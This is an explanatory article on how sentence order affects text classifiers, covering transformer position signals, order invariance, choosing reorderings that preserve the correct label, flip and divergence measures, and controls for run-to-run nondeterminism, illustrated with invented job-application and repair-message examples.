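# Robustness of Text Classifiers to Sentence Reordering and Position Effects

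## How sentence order enters a text classifier's decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, forums use them to flag abusive comments, and some employers use them to sort job applications into a shortlist and a reject pile. For many of these tasks, the order of the sentences should make no difference. For example, a job applicant has the same qualifications whether the application mentions a diploma or a second language first. But a classifier may give the two versions different scores, and sometimes different labels.

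Sentence reordering changes the order of an input's sentences without changing the sentences themselves. Order sensitivity is any change in the classifier's label or score that the reordering causes. A flip is a change of label between two versions of the same input.

### From text to label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A common choice of model is BERT, a language model from Google with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). BERT is an encoder, which means it processes the whole text at once, and each token's vector can draw on the tokens to its left and right. An extra token is placed at the front, and its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the text that follows.

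To make a classifier out of this, developers add one output layer that converts the summary vector into a raw number for each label, known as a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K labels into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Fine-tuning trains the model on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until the right label tends to get the highest probability. When there are only two labels, a single logit z is enough, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 1.45 gives a score of 0.81, and a logit of −0.24 gives 0.44. The program assigns the positive label to any text whose score is at or above a threshold.

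The threshold for turning a score into a label is a choice, and a threshold that fits one model may not fit another. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four language models to score each of 210 résumés for suitability from 0 to 100 and, separately, to shortlist or reject it. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A score can also change substantially without changing the label. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering post, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé in every run.

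Those four models were large language models rather than fine-tuned encoders. Large language models predict the next token of a text, and developers can turn them into classifiers by writing a prompt that contains instructions, the text and the permitted labels. In the prompt used by *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, each label has a letter and the model must answer with exactly one letter. In principle, these models can also provide probabilities. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) describes a method that applies the same softmax to the model's logits for the label tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. But this requires access to the logits, and Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, points out that commercial interfaces typically return only the label, or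 a likelihood figure that can't be compared across providers. The same study found that fine-tuned encoders matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost or less. Newer language models are stronger, but encoders are cheap enough that anyone testing classifiers for order sensitivity is likely to encounter both kinds.

### How position gets in

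Some classifiers cannot be sensitive to order. A bag-of-words model counts how often each word occurs and adds up a weight for each occurrence, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. Reordering whole sentences cannot change the score either, because the word counts stay the same. A model that also counted pairs of neighbouring words within each sentence could distinguish the two examples, but the order of the sentences would still have no effect.

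BERT and nearly all large language models are transformers, and the surprising thing about a transformer is that its core has the same blindness to order. Its main operation, attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. Nothing in that average refers to where a token stands. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, write this out. Let X be a table with one row per token, let T be the transformer, and let P be an operation that shuffles the rows. Then

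T(PX) = P T(X)

Every token ends up with the same vector as before, but in a different row. This includes the extra token at the front, so the summary and the score stay the same. Without position information, a transformer encoder would give the same score to every ordering of the sentences, or even of the words.

The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), adds a position signal to each token's vector. BERT does this with a learned vector for each position, so the word "diploma" enters the first layer as a different list of numbers when it is the fourth token than when it is the fortieth. This difference can affect every later step. Some other models leave the token vectors unchanged and adjust the attention weights according to the distance between two tokens. In those models, reordering sentences changes the distances between tokens in different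 sentences but not between tokens in the same sentence.

Language models that work from left to right have another source of order information. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the opening sentence of a text can't take in anything from the closing one. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) indicates that this restriction can be enough to convey order. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) argue that it also creates a bias towards early tokens, which other parts of the architecture offset. Sentence order can also determine which parts of a long document reach the model, because models accept a limited number of tokens and software often cuts off the rest.

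A classifier with access to position information may not be sensitive to sentence order, because training may not give that information any weight. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) reports on BERT-type models that look for signs of mental illness in people's posts. Shuffling the sentences within each post changed accuracy significantly on one family of test sets but had little effect on another, a difference that could not have been predicted from the architecture alone.

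### Order invariance

The property that an order-insensitive classifier has is order invariance. Write the input as a sequence of sentences x = (s₁, …, s_n), and write πx for the same sentences in the order that a reordering π puts them in. A classifier f is order invariant if

f(x) = f(πx) for every permitted reordering π.

The definition adapts one that *Deep Sets* (2017) gives for functions whose input is a set, which requires invariance under every permutation. That is too strict for text. "A neighbour lent me a ladder. It broke." makes sense in only one order, and a classifier can reasonably treat the two orders differently, which is why the definition includes the word "permitted". *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models* (2020) relaxes the requirement differently, by requiring invariance only on inputs from a given distribution. This is also sensible, since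 a résumé classifier does not have to be order invariant on recipes.

The f in the definition can be either the score or the label. If the score never changes, neither does the label, but the score can change without changing the label. Exact equality is a strict standard for scores, so a tester may prefer to require only that two scores differ by no more than some small amount. Either way, one permitted reordering with a different result is enough to show that a classifier is not invariant. Showing that it is invariant is much harder, because five sentences have 120 orderings and ten have more than 3.6 million.

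### An invented job application

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to screen applications for a post as office manager. The score is the probability of the label "shortlist", and the threshold is 0.50. The employer, the classifier, the application and all the scores are invented. The application has five sentences:

- A: I have six years of experience in hospital administration.
- B: I manage the rota for a team of forty.
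- C: I hold a diploma in bookkeeping.
- D: I was out of work for eight months in 2023.
- E: I speak English and Portuguese.

No sentence leans on another, so any order is acceptable, if not always elegant. The employer tries six.

| Ordering | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0.81 | shortlist |
| B A C E D | 0.77 | shortlist |
| C E A D B | 0.62 | shortlist |
| E D A B C | 0.55 | shortlist |
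| D E C B A | 0.44 | reject |
| A C E B D | 0.71 | shortlist |

One ordering in six changes the label, rejecting an applicant whom the other five would shortlist. (This assumes that the classifier always returns the same score for the same text, which language models do not always do.) Whether the label changes depends on the threshold as much as on the scores. At a threshold of 0.40, all six orderings would receive the same label, and at 0.73, four of the six would lead to rejection. In the rejected version, the spell out of work comes first and the hospital experience comes last, and six orderings are too few to tell which of these caused the rejection.

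A reordering can change the label with low or high confidence, where confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts. The rejection has a confidence of only 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. If the same ordering had scored 0.06, the classifier would still have rejected the application, but with a confidence of 0.94. An employer who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would probably send the first rejection but not the second.

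The six scores can't show whether the change disadvantages a group, because the applicant is the same person throughout. Testing for that requires a demographic swap, an edit that changes only the signal of group membership, such as a name. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported that a classifier of that time gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. More recently, Roy and colleagues added Indian surnames from different caste categories to their résumés and found no significant overall difference in scores. But if applicants from one country customarily open with their personal circumstances and applicants from another with their work history, an order-sensitive classifier could still put the first group at a disadvantage, even if it doesn't respond to names.

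Chen and Xiao (2026) studied a related effect in résumé screening in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They wrote 102 synthetic candidate profiles for 17 occupations and rendered each one in five forms with the same qualifications. Small open language models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores to see which of two candidates ranked higher. Changing the presentation altered that result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The figure was 4% to 5% for two word-matching methods, though the rewrites deliberately kept many of the phrases these methods match. The variants changed wording, structure and layout, so sentence order can explain at most part of the effect. Some of the altered results also corrected a ranking that had been wrong.

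### Other things that can change places

Much of the research on "order" and "position" moves something other than the sentences of the classified text. A prompt like the one in *BTZSC* has at least two orders, one for the sentences and one for the lettered options, and a model can be sensitive to one but not the other. A fine-tuned BERT classifier has no options in its input, so option order cannot affect it.

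The effect of option order is easy to mistake for bias. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, told GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, about a son who builds Lego castles and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked which child was smarter. The model picked whichever child was listed first in the options. Anyone who ran only the version with the son first might have reported gender bias. Newer systems vary considerably in their sensitivity to option order. When *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options on 82 items with five hardware categories, an encoder-type decision model changed its answer on 31.7% of them and a 31-billion-parameter language model on 2.4%.

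Some prompts also include worked examples, which have their own order. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the labels and the order and placement of the examples, but not the sentences of the classified text. They found flip rates from 8.5% to 61.5% across ten language models with reasoning disabled. Reasoning may well matter, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, while models that reason at length before they answer show almost none.

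In hiring, the items reordered are often whole candidates. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared a position effect with demographic effects in hiring, lending and triage. The effect of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049.

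## Choosing reorderings that should not change the label

The definition of order invariance applies only to permitted reorderings, so anyone who runs a test has to decide which ones to permit. The natural rule is to permit a reordering if it leaves the correct label unchanged. Let y(x) be the label that a careful reader would give the text x. Then a reordering π is suitable for x if

y(πx) = y(x)

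Whether a reordering should change the label depends on the text and the task, not on the classifier. For example, shuffling the sentences of an essay about school uniforms doesn't change its topic, but it probably should lower its grade for organisation.

### Where the label survives

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to route messages to departments, and a patient writes, "I have a fever. I have a dry cough. My throat hurts." (This text and those in the table are invented.) Each sentence makes sense alone and none alters the meaning of another, so all six orderings should go to the same department. In the following texts, moving a sentence or two changes the correct label.

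| Task | Original | Reordered | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which product is faulty? | The kettle came on Monday. It leaks. The toaster came on Tuesday. | The kettle came on Monday. The toaster came on Tuesday. It leaks. | kettle → toaster |
| Does the reviewer like the film? | One critic called the film dull. But I disagree. Another called it a masterpiece. | One critic called the film dull. Another called it a masterpiece. But I disagree. | yes → no |
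| Does the phone line work now? | The line went dead. An engineer came. The line came back. | The line came back. An engineer came. The line went dead. | yes → no |

In the first text, readers take "it" to mean the product they have just read about. In the second, "but" marks a contrast with whatever comes right before it. The third text is harder to catch because it has no pronoun or connective that a program could search for. Readers assume that the events happened in the order they are told. A tester who counted a label change on any of these texts as fragility would be marking a correct answer as an error.

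Even a list can have a meaningful order. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that more than 95% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had answer options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. All ten models in the study scored lower after the researchers shuffled the options, and the loss of that logical order may be part of the reason. Similarly, if patients tend to mention their worst symptom first, a classifier that ranks messages by urgency could reasonably use that order, though one that picks a department has little reason to.

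Even when a reordering preserves the label, it can make the text harder to follow, and a good classifier might reasonably give that label a lower score. Testers who compare scores therefore need to choose reorderings more carefully than testers who compare only labels.

### Marking, moving and excluding

Most texts contain some sentences that can move freely and some that can't. Here is an invented message to a landlord, whose classifier sorts repairs into urgent and routine:

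1. The boiler stopped on Friday.
2. It smells of gas.
3. The kitchen tap drips.
4. I reported the damp in March.
5. But nobody came.
6. The front door sticks.

The tester first marks every sentence that depends on another. The obvious signs are pronouns, connectives, phrases like "the other one", and events that have to stay in sequence. In this message, sentence 2 depends on sentence 1, and sentence 5 depends on sentence 4. The tester then moves each dependent sentence and the one it depends on as a block, keeping their order. This leaves four movable units, which can be arranged in 24 ways instead of 720.

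People seem to do something like this when they arrange sentences themselves. *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization* (2011) describes an experiment in which people ordered the sentences of the same summary in several different ways, but certain sentences were always next to each other. The sentences in each of these groups shared a topic, and orderings that broke up the topics received poor grades. The order inside a group could vary, so topic groups are looser than the blocks in the landlord's message. Moving a whole topic at once is more cautious, but it leaves fewer orderings to try.

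Moving sentences in blocks can still change the meaning of a text that refers to its own layout. If the message ended with "The first problem is the most urgent", moving the boiler sentences would make "the first problem" refer to a different repair. The tester should exclude such texts.

Some datasets need much more screening than others. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) describes Facet-Probe, an audit of how 18 AI models that accept text and images respond to changes of order. For the part of the audit that reordered the images in a question, the researchers screened out every item whose question or answer options explicitly referred to an image's position. This removed 52 of the 70 items from one dataset, Mantis-Eval, but only 5 of the 200 from another, MedFrameQA. Without the screen, about three quarters of the Mantis-Eval items would have been questions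 whose correct answer could change with the order.

Paruchuri and colleagues had already sampled image questions for one part of the audit, an analysis of why answers changed, before they applied the screen, so they treated that analysis as exploratory. Screening is easier before running anything. The figure for sentences could differ a lot from the figure for images, since film reviews rarely refer to their own layout, while contracts contain many phrases like "the above" and "as follows".

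### Asking people to check

The last step is to have people label a sample of the reordered texts without showing them the originals. Someone who has read the original knows what a pronoun such as "it" refers to and may not notice that the reordered version is ambiguous.

Another check is to have people compare the two versions. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how language models respond to paraphrases and other small edits, three experts compared originals with their edited versions, using 35 examples for each benchmark and type of edit. Their raw agreement was 0.892. This is a good way to test whether a paraphrase is faithful, but a reordered text contains the same sentences as the original, so it is more useful to check how someone who hasn't seen the original interprets it. Even if all 35 reordered texts in a sample keep their label, the share that lose it in the full set could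 be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

Using a language model to check the reorderings would be cheaper than using human raters. In *Brittlebench*, a model's ratings of paraphrase quality differed from the average human rating by only 0.244 points on a five-point scale, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.447. The model was therefore better at giving a typical rating than at identifying bad paraphrases, which is what screening requires. With reordered texts, the checking model may also be sensitive to sentence order.

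Human readers can respond to sentence order. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, surveyed 200 people about essays altered in eight ways. When the sentences were randomly shuffled, 68.6% of people scored the essay lower than the original and 14.5% scored it higher, with an average drop of 24.2%. Fewer people marked down the shuffled essays than any of the other altered essays. Bad grammar, for example, lowered the score for 91.3% of people. However, every participant saw the original essay, either with its score already given or to score alongside the altered version, which may have made the damage easier to notice.

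There is less evidence about people doing ordinary classification. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared people with five language models, but it changed the instructions and the list of labels, not the text being classified. The changes included typos, capital letters, synonyms, reordered labels, added definitions, new rating scales and requests for a confidence score or an explanation. The human participants rated how offensive a text was or identified the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and each person saw only one version per task.

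People's ratings of offensiveness shifted significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the labels, switched to a seven-point scale, used stronger or weaker label names, added definitions, or asked for a confidence score. People's emotion labels shifted when the researchers put typos in the label names, replaced the original labels with substitutes, or told people to be careful. Capital letters made no significant difference in either task. Overall, typos and reversed label order affected people less than they affected the models.

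The study also shows how easy it is to overestimate a change in human labels. Li and colleagues measured how far the answers under each new version of the instructions were from the answers under the original version. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, but most of the human distance probably came from comparing one small group of ten people with another, because it hardly varied from one change to another (a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.14 for the models). The models gave 100 answers each time. Testers who ask people to label reordered texts would see the same kind of noise. To allow for it, they can have two separate groups label the unchanged originals and use the disagreement between those groups as a baseline for the disagreement that the reordering appears to cause.

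### How far to move the sentences

Two suitable reorderings can differ greatly in how much they disturb a text. One measure of this is Kendall distance, the number of sentence pairs that stand in the opposite order from before. If pos(i) is the new position of the sentence that was originally i-th, then

d(π) = the number of pairs (i, j) with i < j and pos(i) > pos(j)

Five sentences form ten pairs. Reordering A B C D E as A C E B D reverses three of them (B and C, B and E, D and E), so the distance between the two orders is 3. This is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent sentences that turns one order into the other. For n sentences, the largest possible distance is n(n − 1)/2.

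The invented job application from the previous section shows how to use the measure, and also how it can mislead. In order of Kendall distance, its six versions scored as follows:

| Ordering | Kendall distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0 | 0.81 |
| B A C E D | 2 | 0.77 |
| A C E B D | 3 | 0.71 |
| C E A D B | 6 | 0.62 |
| E D A B C | 7 | 0.55 |
| D E C B A | 9 | 0.44 |

The score falls with every increase in distance from the employer's original order. Sentence A, about hospital experience, also tends to come later as the distance grows, so the classifier may just give more weight to the opening sentence. The fall in score does not show that the classifier penalises disorder, since none of these orders is more correct than the others.

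Testers can choose between several designs, which cover different distances. The letters in this table can stand for single sentences or for blocks.

| Design | Result for A B C D E | Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | A C B D E | 1 |
| Position sweep of D | D A B C E, A D B C E, A B D C E, A B C E D | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Exchange of two halves | C D E A B | 6 |
| Reversal | E D C B A | 10 |
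| Full shuffle | any of the 120 orders | 0 to 10, average 5 |

Swapping two adjacent sentences changes the order least of these reorderings and is the most likely to keep the label correct. It works well for finding a pair of sentences whose order matters. But it moves each sentence by only one place, so a classifier could pass every adjacent-swap test and still respond strongly when the last sentence moves to the front.

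A full shuffle covers the whole range of distances, and a random sample of shuffles gives a fair picture of how a classifier behaves across the possible orders. However, full shuffling is also the design most likely to break a text that the tester hasn't divided into blocks. When a shuffle does change the label, the cause is hard to tell because nearly everything has moved. Paruchuri and colleagues drew six random orders for each item, repeating some where fewer than six existed. They fixed the orders before running any model and used the same ones for all 18 models, so that no model got an easier set than another. Tests that reorder sentences would do well to fix and share their orders in the same way.

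Reversal needs only one extra run per text and gives the maximum distance. However, it exchanges the opening and the closing, so a change in the score could come from either end, and with an odd number of sentences the middle one doesn't move. It also reverses every sequence of events. Exchanging the two halves keeps most sentences next to their neighbours. In the example, only B and C are separated. This makes it a good test of large movements in fairly coherent texts, provided the opening doesn't introduce people or terms that the rest of the text needs. With long documents, the exchange can also change which half the software cuts off, so the classifier receives different content as well as a different order.

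A position sweep is the most informative design when the tester already suspects a particular sentence, such as the one about the spell out of work. It places that sentence in every position while keeping the others in the same relative order. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because other sentences shift by a place and the moved sentence gets new neighbours. Sweeping a sentence that has little bearing on the label may also show no effect, even if the classifier gives a lot of weight to the opening. Sweeping all five sentences of the job application would avoid that problem and require only 17 different orders, including the original.

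A language model can also choose the order. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) describes tests that changed the order of sentences in documents given to a language model as source material. The researchers reversed the order, randomized it, or asked a model to put the sentences in its "preferred logical order". A model-chosen order is likely to read better than a random one, but it may also suit the model under test unusually well, particularly if the same model chose it. The test would then underestimate order sensitivity.

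### When a model ignores order that matters

A classifier whose output never changes when sentences are reordered is robust only if their order is irrelevant to the label, and it is failing if the label depends on that order. Most of the evidence for this comes from automated essay scorers, because graders usually reward organisation and a shuffled essay has very little of it.

Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, shuffled the sentences of high-scoring school essays ten times each and tested whether a leading scorer of the time ranked each original above its shuffled copies. It did so in 43% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. They then trained the scorer together with a second network that scored coherence from groups of three neighbouring sentences. If an essay's predicted grade exceeded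 its coherence score by more than a set margin, the system flagged the essay and gave it zero. This raised the figure to 77%, and the system wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the genuine essays. They also tried a simpler method, training the combined system to give shuffled essays a grade of zero, but this badly damaged its grading of normal essays.

Systems used in schools had the same weakness. Myers and Wilson (2023), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of an Automated Writing Evaluation System*, shuffled 100 persuasive essays 30 times each and submitted them to MI Write, which scores students' writing and gives feedback. Shuffling significantly raised the score for idea development, organisation or both in more than a third of the essays. One shuffled essay in favour of computers opened with the writer's move from New York. Its original first sentence, "I believe that computers benefit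 our society", now began the fourth paragraph. The shuffled version scored 23.7, slightly more than the original's 23.5.

Some scorers ignored sentence order more than others. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports that shuffling sentences changed the scores of three systems by 10%, 2% and 3%, the third of which was based on BERT. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) tested a fine-tuned BERT model on essays from an English test, scored from 1 to 5. The model lowered its score by an average of 1.26 points when they swapped words around within half of the sentences, but by only 0.01 when they shuffled the sentences across the whole essay. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, without fine-tuning, lowered their scores by 0.42 and 0.29 points for the shuffled sentences, though the effect was smaller on a second set of essays.

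BERT nevertheless agreed with human graders far better than GPT-4 Turbo, scoring 0.736 against 0.380 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Good agreement on ordinary essays is therefore no evidence that a scorer uses organisation. Students rarely submit essays with their sentences in random order, so a model can learn to predict grades well from spelling, grammar and vocabulary. These scorers all date from 2024 or earlier, and current language models may well mark down a shuffled essay more.

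Forced Invalidation is a method for training models to be more sensitive to word order. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) developed it in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION* for models that keep giving the same answer, often with high confidence, after the words of a question or sentence are scrambled. They cut training examples into pieces of one, two or three words, shuffled the pieces and labelled each scrambled example "invalid". They added this label to the model's options and trained the model on equal numbers of intact and scrambled examples.

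The method worked well on most tasks. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the original BERT model accepted 185 of 967 sentences that the researchers had scrambled in three-word pieces, while the retrained model rejected about 93% of them as invalid. In the question-answering, inference and grammar tasks for which the researchers counted rejections, the retrained models rejected 92% to 100% of scrambled inputs and at most 3.15% of intact ones. The exception was SWAG, a dataset in which the model is given an opening sentence and picks the most likely of four endings. Scrambling the opening sentence still made little difference there. A model could pick the right ending 60% of the time without seeing the opening sentence, so the training did little to make the model use it.

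Al-Negheimish and colleagues scrambled words rather than sentences, but the same method could be tried on shuffled essays. It would do harm in the job application example, because a model that learned to treat every new order as invalid would reject acceptable applications. The "invalid" examples should include only reorderings that break the text, such as one that separates "It smells of gas" from the mention of the boiler.

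## Measuring changed labels, changed scores and random variation

Results from running a classifier on several permitted orderings can be summarised in different ways, which can give very different impressions of the same classifier. The invented job application scored 0.81 in its original order and 0.77, 0.62, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.71 in the other five. Only the 0.44 fell below the threshold of 0.50.

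| Measure | How to compute it | Job application |
|---|---|---|
| Flips relative to the original | share of new orderings whose label differs from the original's | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Pairwise disagreement | share of all pairs of orderings with different labels | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Any-flip | whether more than one label occurs | yes |
| Mean score | average over all six orderings | 0.65 |
| Score range | highest score minus lowest | 0.37 |

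Counting flips relative to the original makes sense if the original order is special, for example because the classifier will receive it in practice. But the result depends heavily on which order is the original. If the applicant had submitted D E C B A, the version that scored 0.44, all five other orderings would have counted as flips. Pairwise disagreement treats every ordering alike. If r of the K orderings give one label and the rest give another, pairwise disagreement is r(K − r) divided by the K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

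The any-flip measure records whether a single text receives more than one label when its sentences are reordered. For a collection, the any-flip rate is the share of texts that do. This is the strictest of the label measures, and it shows whether the order of an applicant's sentences, for example, could have changed the decision.

The score measures also detect score changes that don't change the label. The range depends on only two of the scores, so one unusual ordering can make it large. The average absolute change from the original score, which is 0.19 here, uses all the scores.

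### Comparing whole sets of probabilities

A classifier with more than two labels returns several probabilities, and a tester may want one number for how much they all moved. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common choice. Let p_k and q_k be the probabilities of label k under two orderings, and let m_k be their average. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k / m_k)

The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no label has a nonzero probability in both. It is 0.109 between the application's original order and the rejected one, but only 0.002 between the original and B A C E D.

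The same change in score gives a larger divergence when the classifier is nearly certain. Moving from 0.89 to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.037, while moving from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.007. The divergence also doesn't depend on the threshold, so a score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the applicant's label but gives a divergence of about 0.0003. Testers should therefore report both the divergence and a measure of flips.

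### Why accuracy can hide flips

None of these measures requires knowing the correct label. When testers do know it, they often compare accuracy before and after reordering, but this can miss most of the changed labels. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 texts into two categories. After reordering, 10 of its labels go from right to wrong and 9 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point even though 19 labels have changed.

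Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, changed the letters attached to the answer options in 50 multiple-choice reasoning questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 39 right before the change and 39 after. However, 11 of its answers had changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The researchers picked this case after collecting their data because the changes cancel out so clearly, so it may not be typical.

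Other edits that shouldn't matter can also change results on individual questions without changing overall accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on one exam, MMLU-Pro, did not change. But its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, and in the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by an average of 19.7 points.

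Worst-order accuracy counts a text as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every ordering tried, so gains can't cancel losses. If "shortlist" is the correct label for the job application, the application counts as an error, even though the classifier got it right under five of the six orderings. In Satla and Nagaraj's example, GPT-4o answered 31 of the 50 questions correctly in all three versions (the original, new letters, and a new order of options), so an accuracy of 78% becomes a worst-case accuracy of 62%.

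Accuracy and the any-flip rate do constrain each other. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove two limits for multiple-choice questions with reordered options, and the same reasoning applies to sentences. A text that keeps its label under every ordering is either always right or always wrong, so it cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy between two orderings. That difference is therefore never larger than the any-flip rate. In the other direction, a text that flips must be wrong at least once. If A is the average accuracy over the K orderings, then

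any-flip rate ≤ K(1 − A)

A classifier that averages 98% accuracy over six orderings of each text can flip, or change its label, on at most 12% of texts (6 × 2%). At 80% accuracy, the same formula gives 120%, so it sets no limit. A low flip rate doesn't imply high accuracy, since a classifier that gives every text the same label never flips.

A flip rate also does not show which way the labels move. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reordered answer options for a Llama model under two different prompts and reports statistically indistinguishable flip rates of 54.7% and 53.3%. But under the second prompt, the model mostly stopped favouring particular positions, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 5.56 to 0.81. In a two-label task, a tester can count the flips in each direction separately.

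### Why an any-flip rate needs its K

Trying more orderings can only reveal more flips, so an any-flip rate means little without the number of orderings behind it. Suppose a classifier has two labels and, for every text, each ordering independently has a 5% chance of producing the less common one. A text avoids flipping only if all K orderings agree, so

any-flip rate = 1 − 0.95^K − 0.05^K

| Orderings tried (K) | Any-flip rate | Expected pairwise disagreement |
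|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A reader who compared one study's rate at K = 20 with another's at K = 2 could easily conclude that one classifier was far more fragile. Pairwise disagreement avoids this problem because its expected value doesn't depend on how many orderings the tester draws.

The formula for converting a rate from one K to another works only if all texts are equally unstable. Suppose instead that a tenth of the texts have an even chance of either label under each ordering and the rest never change. The less common label still appears 5% of the time on average, but the any-flip rate is 5% at K = 2 and 9.7% at K = 6, and it never exceeds 10%.

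A tester who has kept the individual labels can calculate the exact chance of finding a flip with a smaller K. The job application was rejected in one of its six orderings. A random choice of two orderings would include that one a third of the time, and a random choice of three would include it half the time.

Ok and colleagues measured how the number of orderings tested affects the flip rate for eight open models answering four-option questions. The average flip rate was 37.7% with four orderings of the options and 47.2% with all 24. On average, about one in ten questions whose answers stayed the same across one set of four orderings flipped on another, equally balanced set.

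The choice of texts also affects how often a model flips. In *Maya a1*, the decision model flipped on 19.7% of English questions when the researchers reordered the options, but on 36.4% of questions in languages where it was close to guessing. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore use the same texts as well as the same K.

### Running the same input again

Some label changes in a reordering test may have nothing to do with order. A small classifier running on the tester's own computer normally returns the same score for the same text, but a language model on a company's servers often doesn't. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Outputs still vary at temperature 0, even though the model always picks the most probable token at that setting.

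Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The output for one text can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that successive requests may also go to different hardware.

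These differences are usually tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This complicates tests of order sensitivity, because texts near the threshold are also the ones whose labels a small reordering effect could change.

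The variation can be large. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on the same questions at temperature 0. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation puzzles, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. It got 88% of the mathematics questions right in at least one run and 44% right in every run. The researchers also ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, and its outputs did not vary.

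The remedy is a same-input control, which runs the unchanged text repeatedly and measures how often the label changes anyway. The number of runs has to match. Since any-flip rates rise with K, a test with six orderings needs a control with six runs of one ordering. Paruchuri and colleagues subtract one from the other:

excess = any-flip rate over K orderings − any-flip rate over K runs of the same ordering

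Ok and colleagues made a similar comparison, using pairs of runs, for three recent OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions. They reordered the answer options.

| Model | Any flip, four orderings | Two runs, same order | Two runs, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

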